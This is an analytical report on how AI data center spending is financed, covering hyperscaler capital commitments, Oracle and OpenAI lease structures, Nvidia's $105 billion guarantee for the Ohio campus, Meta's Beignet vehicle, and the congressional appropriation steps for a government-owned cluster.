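Most of Alphabet's June total was for long-term supply agreements, which reserve factories' future output of data center equipment and parts. The rest included energy and the rights to show videos and other content. The energy contracts run for up to 26 years and generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less.

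These commitments aren't debt, because Alphabet hasn't received the goods yet, but it can't simply back out of them. In June, it expected to complete the supply contracts by about 2030. If the newer ones follow the same schedule, Alphabet has already promised to spend about $215 billion a year until then, slightly more than its capital expenditure for 2026. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because some of the money will go to electricity, content and parts for chip systems that Alphabet sells. Still, if demand fell in 2028, Alphabet couldn't cut its spending to zero.

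Adding the $924 billion to Alphabet's yearly spending would count some money twice, because when a promised server arrives and Alphabet pays for it, the same dollars move from commitments to capital expenditure. Alphabet also reported $152 billion in leases that haven't started and other obligations, and it has promised to cover some other companies' data center bills if their tenants don't pay.

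### Why published totals differ

Estimates of what "big tech" will spend in 2026 run from under $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total for 2026 | Companies | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| over $690 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | cash spending in each company's own financial year (FactSet) |
| $720–740 billion | the same, without Oracle | company forecasts, some of which include leases (Fitzgerald) |
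| close to $800 billion | all five | company forecasts for the calendar year, including finance leases and customer prepayments (FactSet) |
| $957 billion | all five, plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | forecast by the research firm TrendForce |

The last total comes from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, whose title refers to the same nine companies, four of them Chinese.

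A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. The company commits to years of payments but pays little cash at the start. Epoch AI leaves these leases out because it compares cash spent with cash received, but they belong in a measure of how much computing the companies are adding. Fitzgerald's total mixes the two methods, since Amazon forecasts cash spending and Microsoft includes finance leases.

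All of these totals include spending on things other than AI and spending outside the United States. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, accounted for 65% of what Amazon spent in the third quarter, or $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion.

At most about $490 billion of the $730 billion total is comparable to spending on a national AI project. Removing 35% of Amazon's spending leaves about $650 billion, and about $490 billion of that is in the United States if the country's share is 75%, in line with its share of AI supercomputing. The comparable amount is lower because the $490 billion still includes ordinary cloud computing and some offices.

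A lower estimate counts only processors and servers. FactSet expected the five companies to spend $380 billion on them in 2026, and 75% of that is $285 billion. This is probably too low because it leaves out buildings and power equipment, so a fair figure is between two fifths and two thirds of the headline total. In early 2026, AI investment ran at 1.4% of US economic output, or roughly $440 billion a year. That is within the range, although it includes spending by other companies.

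Even the lower estimate is more than Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year, although the companies spread their money over dozens of sites.

### What could stop the spending

Oracle is the closest to its borrowing limit. On July 9, S&P cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. S&P cited Oracle's rising capital expenditure, negative free cash flow and reliance on a few customers, a reference mainly to its contract with OpenAI. Many funds can't buy bonds rated below investment grade. Another cut would put Oracle below that level while it needs to raise about $40 billion in debt and shares for its current financial year.

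The other four have far more room to borrow. Their total debt is at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and lower still after subtracting their cash. FactSet considers downgrades unlikely in the short to medium term. Investors still want their bonds. In a recent $25 billion sale, Amazon got orders for 2.5 times the amount it was selling, down from 3.2 times in March.

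Shareholders have been less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, which cut its market value by $500 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). That is almost six times what its share sale was meant to raise. Amazon and Meta fell about 7% after their own reports, while Microsoft rose about 4%. A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, but the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

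Alphabet's share price fell partly because of its spending and partly because search growth slowed. Revenue from Google Search and related services grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter and 19% in the one before that. The slowdown may be a bigger threat than the lower share price, because advertising pays for much of Alphabet's building. If AI products take users away from search, Alphabet could lose some of the cash it needs for data centers.

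Reuters (2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the Bank warned in late November that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that trouble in one part of the market could spread more easily to others. The largest cloud companies were on track to sell over $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

Alphabet's and Amazon's accounts show some of the circularity. Google's future cloud revenue includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture it partly owns, though this is only about 3% of the total. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, which is also a customer. Those gains were on paper, so Amazon would have to sell the shares to pay for data centers with them.

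US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in August that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, because they were competing with the government for lenders. Patterson and Mallaby discussed a Bank of America survey from the same month, in which almost 40% of fund managers named AI spending by hyperscalers as the most likely source of a debt market panic.

Mallaby thought Bessent had the problem backwards. He saw the federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year as the main reason interest rates were high for everyone, including AI companies. He also noted that the largest technology companies had started the boom with very little debt. I think his argument is convincing for Alphabet or Microsoft, but it doesn't cover Oracle or the smaller firms that build data centers for others.

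### Whether the revenue will keep up

The companies defend their spending by saying that customers are already paying. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the third quarter to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported revenue growth of 82% for the previous quarter. AWS grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeded supply.

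Customers have also signed multi-year contracts. Alphabet has $567.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and AWS has $578 billion, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The companies will receive this money only if their customers can pay, and FactSet warns that much of the business depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google Cloud's results give a rough estimate of the returns on data centers. Its quarterly operating income rose $7.5 billion from a year earlier, equivalent to about $30 billion a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure in those 12 months was $160 billion. If that spending produced all of the extra income, it earned 19% a year, well above what Alphabet pays on its bonds.

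The true return could be lower, because older equipment produced some of the income and because depreciation on the newest machines has barely started. It could also be higher, because Alphabet had $123 billion of assets in June that weren't yet in service and so couldn't earn anything, and because some of the new equipment supports Search and YouTube.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would take its revenue from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. At its current profit margin of 39%, AWS would then earn about $140 billion a year in operating income, well short of the $220 billion that Amazon is spending in 2026. To cover that much spending, Amazon would also need cash from its other businesses or more outside money. Jassy told investors that Amazon can fund its plan.

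How much this spending reduces profit each year depends on how long the chips stay useful. Servers and networking equipment made up as much as $33 billion of Alphabet's third-quarter spending. Spreading that cost over six years reduces profit by about $5.6 billion a year, while spreading it over three would reduce profit by $11 billion a year. The investor Michael Burry has argued that companies assume too long a life. FactSet finds that the market supports the companies' assumption for now, because rents and second-hand prices are holding up well even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago. However, those prices partly reflect a shortage of computing power. If demand weakened, they would probably fall, and companies would have to write off their machines faster while earning less from them.

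## How Stargate and its sites are financed through leases, loans and guarantees

OpenAI can't pay for data centers out of its earnings, as Microsoft and Alphabet did until recently. In late 2025 it expected revenue of $13 billion for the year and no profit until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Expose*. Yet it had signed contracts for $610 billion of computing: $300 billion from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave. OpenAI promises to pay for its clusters over many years, and other companies borrow against that promise to build them.

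### How a lease turns into a loan

A developer buys the land, puts up the building and owns it, and a tenant leases it, often for 15 or 20 years. Banks and bond investors lend the developer most of the construction cost because they expect the rent to repay them, so they care more about the tenant's finances than the developer's. If the tenant looks too weak, a stronger company can provide a backstop, which is a promise to cover part of the loss if the tenant fails.

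The developer usually sets up a special-purpose company, which owns one project and borrows against it. If the project fails, the lenders can take the building, but they generally can't claim the developer's other property.

Suppose a developer builds a $10 billion data center, not counting the chips. The developer puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion at 7% over 20 years, with loan payments of $755 million a year. The tenant pays $1 billion a year in rent and covers the running costs, so the developer keeps $245 million a year.

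After five years the tenant goes bankrupt, and the developer still owes $6.9 billion. It finds a new tenant, but the new rent is $600 million a year, $155 million less than the loan payments. Over the remaining 15 years, that gap has a present value of about $1.4 billion. The lenders bear this loss unless a full backstop requires the guarantor to pay it. Either way, the developer loses its profit.

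The backstop costs the guarantor nothing unless the tenant fails. In the meantime it lets the developer borrow more cheaply, or borrow at all.

### Stargate since January 2025

President Trump announced Stargate on January 21, 2025. OpenAI described it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to start immediately. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX promised equity, which is money given in return for a share of ownership. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The announcement didn't include how much each investor would put in or how much of the $500 billion would be borrowed.

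The sites now called Stargate have different owners, lenders and leases. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus and Oracle owns the chips. In New Mexico, Oracle agreed to rent a site called Project Jupiter from an outside developer. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI rents directly from SB Energy, a data center and power company that SoftBank controls. OpenAI (2026) announced its partnership with SB Energy in January "as part of Stargate", and SoftBank's lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2026) called Milam County a Stargate site.

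In practice, Stargate has become a brand for data centers that serve OpenAI. It isn't a $500 billion fund that OpenAI can draw on, and each site needs its own financing.

Abilene is the most advanced Stargate site. In November 2026, almost halfway through Stargate's four-year plan, Oracle described the site as close to completion. Its $31.2 billion cost is about 6% of the planned $500 billion.

In July 2025, OpenAI said that a new 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle would bring Stargate's capacity under development, including Abilene, to more than 5 gigawatts. At $38 to $60 billion per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost $190 to $300 billion. But "under development" can mean anything from a finished building to a site without permits.

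### Oracle's $300 billion contract

At Abilene and in New Mexico, Oracle rents the buildings from developers, supplies the chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the developer, and the developer repays its lenders.

If the $300 billion contract covers the 4.5 gigawatts announced in July 2025 and lasts five years, OpenAI will pay $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. The annual price per gigawatt is within the $10 to $20 billion range that Cape Fear Advisors found for long contracts. The annual total is as much as the revenue OpenAI expected, in late 2025, to receive from all its customers in 2027.

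Oracle has to pay for much of this before OpenAI pays Oracle, which is one reason S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB- in July 2026.

The New Mexico site shows how a problem for one party in a financing deal can affect the others. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle's promise to rent the site helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks in 2025. In the summer of 2026, the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserves Oracle's right to delay payments because of events outside its control.

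The notice didn't cancel the lease, and Oracle says the project is on schedule. But the developer owes interest on its loans whether or not the rent has started. At 7%, a year's delay would cost about $1.3 billion in interest on $18 billion of loans. Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar when Peck wrote, and investors briefly demanded higher returns on other data center debt that relied on Oracle as a tenant.

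Two months later, on November 20, Oracle said it had "all the funding we need" to fulfill its contract with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*. At the start of November, Oracle had raised $9.9 billion by selling shares at $116 each and $10 billion by selling bonds. The bonds fall due between 2029 and 2046 and pay 7% to 8.65% interest, compared with an average of 4.8% on Alphabet's dollar bonds.

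Oracle also said it wouldn't raise more than this $20 billion from investors for its building program through the 2030 financial year, apart from refinancing old debt. That is half of what it had been expected to need for the current financial year alone, although it may have raised some of the difference before November. The rest of the plan relies on suppliers letting Oracle pay later and on some customers bringing their own hardware or paying in advance.

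"Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle expects to be able to build what it promised, not that OpenAI can pay for it. Oracle forecasts positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 financial year and at least $30 billion in 2029, and it would struggle to meet those forecasts if its largest customer fell behind on its payments.

### SoftBank's several stakes in OpenAI

SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI and controls SB Energy, which builds data centers for OpenAI. SoftBank also plans to rent some of SB Energy's capacity. In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI each put $500 million into SB Energy.

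SoftBank can raise more money without selling its OpenAI shares by using them as security for a loan. Suppose it borrows $10 billion against shares worth $30 billion. If the shares fall to $15 billion, the loan rises from a third of their value to two thirds, and the lender can demand cash or more security. If SoftBank can't provide it, the lender can sell the shares, which may push the price down further. Shares in a company that isn't on the stock market are also harder to value and sell quickly.

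This kind of borrowing makes SoftBank a weaker source of support for OpenAI's data centers than its size suggests. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, SB Energy would lose its main tenant and OpenAI's shares would fall. SoftBank would have to find cash for its lenders and its subsidiary at the same time.

### The Ohio campus

OpenAI's largest lease is for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, at and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 17 that it would rent about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity there for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032.

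Nvidia estimates the total cost of such infrastructure at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt (Hong 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). At that rate, eight gigawatts would cost $400 to $480 billion. New power plants and transmission lines would bring the total to between $440 and $520 billion, in line with the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than $500 billion. The whole campus would therefore cost about half as much as a trillion-dollar cluster, and it would be a single cluster only if one network connected all 17 buildings.

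No one company is paying for all of it:

| Part of the campus | Who pays first | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Land and data center buildings | SB Energy, its shareholders and lenders | about $96 billion at Epoch AI's average price |
| Gas power plants | Japanese funding through a trade agreement | $33.3 billion |
| Transmission lines | SB Energy and SoftBank, with the utility AEP Ohio | $4.2 billion |
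| First set of chips | OpenAI, with financing still to be announced | roughly $280–380 billion |

The chip estimate comes from NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, which projects $150 to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips in the first 4.25 gigawatts. The table applies the same rate to the full 8 gigawatts.

SB Energy is very small for a project of this size. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $138.7 million, mostly from renewable energy, and a net loss of $3.21 billion, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). It has no data center in operation. It hadn't started building the Ohio campus when it filed to go public, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*.

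SB Energy reports $430 billion of future data center revenue from signed leases for almost 9 gigawatts. Over 20 years, that would be about $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt, less than a fifth of the rate implied by Oracle's contract, mostly because Oracle supplies chips and SB Energy doesn't. At SB Energy's rate, OpenAI would owe about $19 billion a year for the finished Ohio campus, excluding chips.

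According to SB Energy's filing, each of the 17 buildings has its own lease with an OpenAI affiliate (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). Separate leases should make it easier to borrow for a few buildings at a time instead of raising the whole sum before construction starts.

In August, SB Energy still hadn't settled how to pay for the campus. People familiar with the plans told Rooprai and Bautzer (*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*) that the company would first raise equity from a stock market listing and perhaps from SoftBank, then turn to project loans and possibly bonds. SB Energy hoped to raise $5 to $7 billion from the listing, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until 2027 to list.

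Other investors have promised smaller amounts. The investment firm Ares provided $800 million in January through preferred shares that SB Energy can buy back. Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in August. The draft prospectus shows Nvidia committing $3 billion in total through two purchases linked to the listing, one at 10% below the listing price, according to 李 in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*.

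This equity totals at most about $12 billion, including the $1 billion from SoftBank and OpenAI. At Epoch AI's average price, the first nine buildings in Ohio would cost about $51 billion without chips. Lenders would have to supply more than three quarters of that even if SB Energy spent none of its equity in Texas.

SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in return for OpenAI's lease in Milam County. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June. w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* explains that SB Energy treats them as a discount on OpenAI's payments. Their rise in value was also one of the main reasons for SB Energy's $3.21 billion loss in the first half, so not all of that loss was money it spent.

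CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reported in March that the $33.3 billion of Japanese funding pays for gas plants under a US-Japan trade and investment agreement. The US government controls the power, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also talked to him about the site.

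The Ohio plants cost about $3.6 billion per gigawatt ($33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts), more than three times Berg and Ho's estimate for a national project. At that price, the 18.5 gigawatts in the corrected version of their calculation would cost about $67 billion instead of $20 billion, which is still only about 9% of the project's budget.

Permits cover much less power than the announcements do. The first gas plant to seek approval would supply at most 2 gigawatts, about a fifth of the planned total. Its developer wants to start construction in early 2027 and open it in the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The first 800 megawatts of data centers can mostly use existing power lines, but the other 7.2 gigawatts need new power plants and transmission lines.

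The federal government is contributing less land than the March announcement suggested. The Energy Department is making some of the old uranium site available through a federal program that offers land for data centers, but SB Energy expects to put a substantial majority of the buildings on private land nearby.

**Local taxes.** Pike County would help by exempting each building from property tax for 15 years, and SB Energy would pay up to $1.5 billion instead, according to the county's draft terms (Pike County, 2026). Of that, $120 million is due in early payments even if no building opens. After that, SB Energy would pay $5.4 million a year for each operating building, or about 0.1% of what an average building on the campus would cost without chips. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the county commissioners approved the terms on November 18, but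 that the terms aren't binding.

Chip financing is the biggest gap in the plan. In July, Nvidia was discussing up to $350 billion of financing for OpenAI's chip purchases, but the August announcements included no such deal. OpenAI says it will meet its lease commitments from revenue and from money it raises from investors. Nvidia is also working with six firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up ways for outside investors to finance computing. It hopes these will provide more than $500 billion over time, but the final agreements weren't signed when it announced the effort.

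### What Nvidia has guaranteed

Nvidia has agreed to provide a backstop for the Ohio campus because Oracle isn't acting as an intermediary between OpenAI and the lenders there. Nvidia argues that the leading AI companies are growing faster than their credit records and can't get decades-long leases without help. In return, every AI chip on the campus will come from Nvidia.

The backstop is a residual value guarantee, which promises that an asset will be worth at least a set amount. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares it to the arrangement behind a car lease. If OpenAI misses its lease payments or becomes insolvent and defaults, this is what happens:

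1. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same rent.
2. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed minimum and what SB Energy recovers. Its total payments can't exceed $105 billion.
4. OpenAI has to repay Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

Nvidia can also take over a lease itself or help find a new tenant. The fourth step gives Nvidia a legal claim against a company that has just failed to pay its rent, so Nvidia might recover very little.

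Nvidia hasn't promised to pay all of OpenAI's rent, but some of its payment under the guarantee would replace rent that OpenAI failed to pay. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes Nvidia's filing, which measures the shortfall against the guaranteed minimum value "of a lease". Nvidia has also said that its support covers some lease and power payments. Dina therefore separates the two too sharply in saying that the guarantee covers what the buildings are worth, not what OpenAI owes.

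Nvidia's $105 billion liability cap comes to almost $25 billion per gigawatt, about twice Epoch AI's average for a building, its land and its utility works. One reason is that the guaranteed value also includes power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. The agreement also contains a formula for the landlord's equity, so the guarantee may protect some of SB Energy's investment as well as its lenders.

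Nvidia's guarantee starts only when each lease does, as buildings open between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI also pays nothing until a building is ready. If a building is late or never finished, SB Energy and its lenders have neither rent nor the guarantee to rely on. This risk is especially important because SB Energy has never opened a data center.

The guarantee lasts for up to 20 years but stops early if OpenAI ends the lease or gets "a satisfactory credit rating". After that, the lenders would have to rely on OpenAI alone. They would want to know whether the guarantee comes back if the rating later falls.

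The guarantee covers only the first nine buildings, which total about 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia can choose to cover the other eight, and if it doesn't, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE.

Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia is supporting a customer that will spend the money it raises on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia rejects the label, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. But the guarantee matters only if OpenAI can't pay, which would be most likely if demand for AI computing fell. SB Energy would then struggle to find a new tenant, the site would sell for less, and Nvidia would have to pay on the guarantee while selling fewer chips.

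Nvidia can probably afford the risk today. The full $105 billion is slightly less than its data center revenue for one quarter, and selling one generation of chips for the first nine buildings would bring in more than that. The risk would grow if it made many such promises. Nvidia says it will support only selected sites, but other companies, including Alphabet, are making similar promises.

### Why $250 billion became $105 billion

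In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion for the Ohio campus. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day as investors worried about circular financing. On August 14, the newspaper reported that the planned guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion. Three days later, the companies signed a guarantee of $105 billion.

The two amounts cover different parts of the campus:

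| | July talks | August agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum guarantee | about $250 billion | $105 billion |
| IT capacity covered | whole campus, about 8 gigawatts | first 4.25 gigawatts |
| Guarantee per gigawatt | about $31 billion | about $25 billion |
| What it covers | the lease and debt financing | the shortfall below a guaranteed minimum value |

The 10-gigawatt project in the July reports is the same campus that NVIDIA (2026) describes as having 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, supported by 10 gigawatts of power generation.

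About $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction comes from covering fewer buildings, and about $28 billion comes from a lower guarantee per gigawatt. The cut reduced Nvidia's risk for now, but Nvidia could reverse most of the cut by using its option. Extending the August terms to the whole campus would raise its maximum exposure to almost $200 billion. These figures don't include the chips.

### Whether the Ohio campus belongs to Stargate

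The campus shares several backers with Stargate. SoftBank controls the developer of the campus, and OpenAI is the tenant. In fall 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank also said that Stargate would include a site in the Midwest, and readers could assume they meant this campus.

Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia used the name Stargate when they announced the deal in August, although OpenAI had used it for the SB Energy partnership in January. Data Center Frontier treated a link to Stargate as an obvious possibility in March, before the campus had a tenant. The evidence so far supports treating the campus as a separate OpenAI project and excluding its cost from Stargate's $500 billion unless the companies say otherwise.

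Whether a site is labeled part of Stargate makes little difference to a lender, who needs to know who signed the lease and who guarantees it. The label matters more to anyone adding up announcements, because including the Ohio campus could make Stargate appear to have reached its $500 billion target when most of the money for the campus hasn't been raised.

### Meta's special-purpose company

Meta has a much stronger business than OpenAI, but it also used outside borrowers for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. The deal created a special-purpose company called Beignet Investor. Blue Owl, an investment firm, paid about $3 billion for 80% of it, and Meta kept 20% in return for $1.3 billion it had already spent.

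Beignet then sold $27 billion of bonds that fall due in 2049, and the investment company Pimco bought $18 billion of them. About 86% of the total was therefore borrowed. The debt appears in Beignet's accounts and not in Meta's, although Meta's rent will repay it. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said it had also given the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation.

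Meta's guarantee is similar to the one Nvidia is giving for a site that somebody else uses, except that Meta uses the site itself.

| | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Ohio campus | Hyperion, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and borrower | outside developer | SB Energy | Beignet |
| Tenant | Oracle, to serve OpenAI | OpenAI | Meta |
| Known borrowing | about $18 billion in bank loans | not settled in August 2026 | $27 billion in bonds |
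| What lenders rely on | Oracle's lease | OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee | Meta's lease and guarantee |

Meta pays more interest to keep debt out of its own accounts. A reader's comment on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog article puts the extra interest at about one percentage point, which would be $270 million a year on $27 billion. The source is weak, but some premium makes sense because the bondholders have a claim on one site and a set of contracts, not on the whole of Meta.

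Meta has therefore promised to pay more than its reported debt shows. The same is true of Oracle and OpenAI, whose leases let developers borrow billions that are recorded as the developers' debt.

### Who loses if OpenAI stops paying

The losses would depend on when OpenAI failed. If it failed in 2027, before any building in Ohio opened, Nvidia's guarantee wouldn't yet apply. If it failed in 2031, the guarantee would cover the first nine buildings, but OpenAI might also still owe money for chips on the site.

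| Who | What they could lose | What would reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its use of the computers, and the value of its shares and warrants in SB Energy; it would also owe Nvidia for any guarantee payments | it owes no rent on unfinished buildings |
| Oracle | what remains of the $300 billion contract, while it still owes rent and bond interest | it can rent its chips to other customers |
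| Banks that lent to the New Mexico developer | up to $18 billion, if Oracle fails as well | Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays |
| SB Energy's shareholders | their investment, up to all of it | rent from a new tenant, a sale, and perhaps part of Nvidia's guarantee |
| SB Energy's lenders in Ohio | loans on unfinished buildings, and any losses that Nvidia's guarantee doesn't cover | rent from a new tenant, a sale, and Nvidia's guarantee on buildings that have opened |
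| Nvidia | up to $105 billion, plus its SB Energy shares and future chip sales | it can take over leases, and it has a claim against OpenAI |
| SoftBank | the value of its stakes in OpenAI and SB Energy; lenders could demand more security for any loan against its OpenAI shares | its other investments |
| Japanese funders of the gas plants | income from the plants' main customer | the plants can sell power to the grid |
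| Pike County | $5.4 million a year for each building that closes | it keeps the early payments it has already received |
| Investors in Meta's Louisiana bonds | nothing directly, though the bonds could fall in price | Meta is the tenant |

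## How Congress would fund a government-owned cluster

Money can leave the US Treasury only under an appropriation that Congress has made by law, so a president who wants a government-owned cluster has to ask Congress to pay for it. The money goes through four steps:

1. Congress authorizes the project, which creates it and sets its rules.
2. Congress appropriates the money and so gives an agency budget authority, or permission to commit it.
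3. The agency obligates the money by signing contracts, placing orders and hiring people.
4. The Treasury makes outlays as the bills arrive.

Congress mainly controls how much agencies may commit, for what and when, but it generally has no direct control over the payments (Saturno, 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*).

### Authorization

An authorization law for a cluster would name the agency in charge, state what the computers are for and grant any special contracting powers, but such laws usually provide no money.

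The choice of agency affects how easily Congress can find the money, because 12 subcommittees each write one part of the yearly budget. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026) lists $58 billion for the 2026 energy and water bill, which funds the Energy Department and its laboratories, and $838.7 billion for the defense bill. A trillion-dollar cluster at $200 billion a year would more than quadruple the energy and water bill but raise the defense bill by only 24%. It would also cost slightly more each year than the bill for labor, health and education.

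### Appropriation

Congress has to decide how long the money lasts. By default, an agency can commit the money only in the fiscal year for which Congress appropriates it. Congress can instead provide multi-year money, which lasts until a set date, or no-year money, which lasts until the agency has spent it. A cluster needs one of the longer kinds, because a late permit or a shortage of electrical transformers could easily push a contract into the next year.

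Congress also has to choose between paying for the project at the start and paying in installments. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, prefers payment at the start. OMB's *Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025) requires enough money to complete a "useful segment" of a project before an agency commits any of that money. A segment is useful if it would be worth having even if Congress never paid for another one.

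A trillion-dollar cluster might consist of 20 one-gigawatt buildings at $50 billion each. If each building counts as a segment, Congress could pay for four a year. If it stopped after two years, the government would still have 8 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity of Colossus 2. But if the project's purpose is a training run that needs all 20 buildings at once, OMB could treat the cluster as indivisible and require the full $1 trillion at the start. That is 62% of what the 12 appropriations bills provided in 2026.

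Advance appropriations are a compromise in which a single law could provide, for example, $200 billion for each of the next five years. Each amount counts in the budget for the year it becomes available. The agency can plan around the full sum, and Congress needs to vote again only if it wants to take the money back. OMB warns that this makes a project look cheap in its first year and leaves less room for other spending later.

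The third choice is the kind of bill:

| Bill | Senate votes usually needed | Advantage for a cluster | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation | 60 to end debate | follows the normal yearly process | competes with everything else in the same bill |
| Supplemental appropriation with an emergency designation | 60 to end debate | can pass at any time, outside the usual spending limits | still adds to the deficit |
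| Budget reconciliation | simple majority | can provide several years of money without yearly votes | senators can strike out provisions that don't mainly affect the budget |

An emergency designation is less useful than it was a few years ago because fiscal year 2027 has no enforceable legal cap on appropriations, though the committees' own limits still apply.

Reconciliation is probably the most realistic route for a president whose party has only a narrow majority. The administration has already requested $350 billion of defense money this way, on top of a regular request of $1.154 trillion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. The serious drawback for an AI project is that rules on who may use the computers, or how to protect them from spies, might be removed from a reconciliation bill. Congress could then pay for the cluster before agreeing on those rules.

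### Obligation

Alphabet has promised $924 billion of purchases, but a federal agency can't commit to spending far ahead on its own authority. The Antideficiency Act bans agencies from committing more money than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before Congress appropriates it. The ban dates from 1870, when Congress wanted to stop agencies from running up bills that it then felt it had to pay. An official who knowingly breaks the law can face a fine or prison.

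The agency can sign a longer contract if Congress allows it, but the government is firmly committed only to the first year and owes the rest only if Congress provides the money. A chip supplier that wants a five-year order before it expands a factory would be relying on five votes, unless Congress had appropriated the full sum at the start.

### Outlays from a trillion-dollar appropriation

Suppose Congress appropriates $200 billion a year for five years. Builders receive 20% of each appropriation in its first year, 50% in its second and 30% in its third, the same pace as the $50 billion site in the opening section. Congress doesn't raise taxes or cut other spending, so the Treasury borrows all the money, including what it needs to pay the interest.

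The table uses an interest rate of 5%, close to the 10-year Treasury yield at the start of December 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs*, 2026). Each year's interest is 5% of the debt at the start of the year plus 5% of half that year's outlays, because those outlays are spread over the year.

| Year | New appropriation | Outlays | Interest | Added to the deficit |
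|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 billion | $40 billion | $1 billion | $41 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $140 billion | $6 billion | $146 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $14 billion | $214 billion |
| 4 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $25 billion | $225 billion |
| 5 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $36 billion | $236 billion |
| 6 | none | $160 billion | $47 billion | $207 billion |
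| 7 | none | $60 billion | $55 billion | $115 billion |
| Total | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $184 billion | $1.18 trillion |

From the eighth year on, interest would cost about $59 billion a year, even if the government bought nothing more. If Congress appropriated the whole $1 trillion in the first year and construction went at the same pace, the deficits would be the same and only the appropriation column would change.

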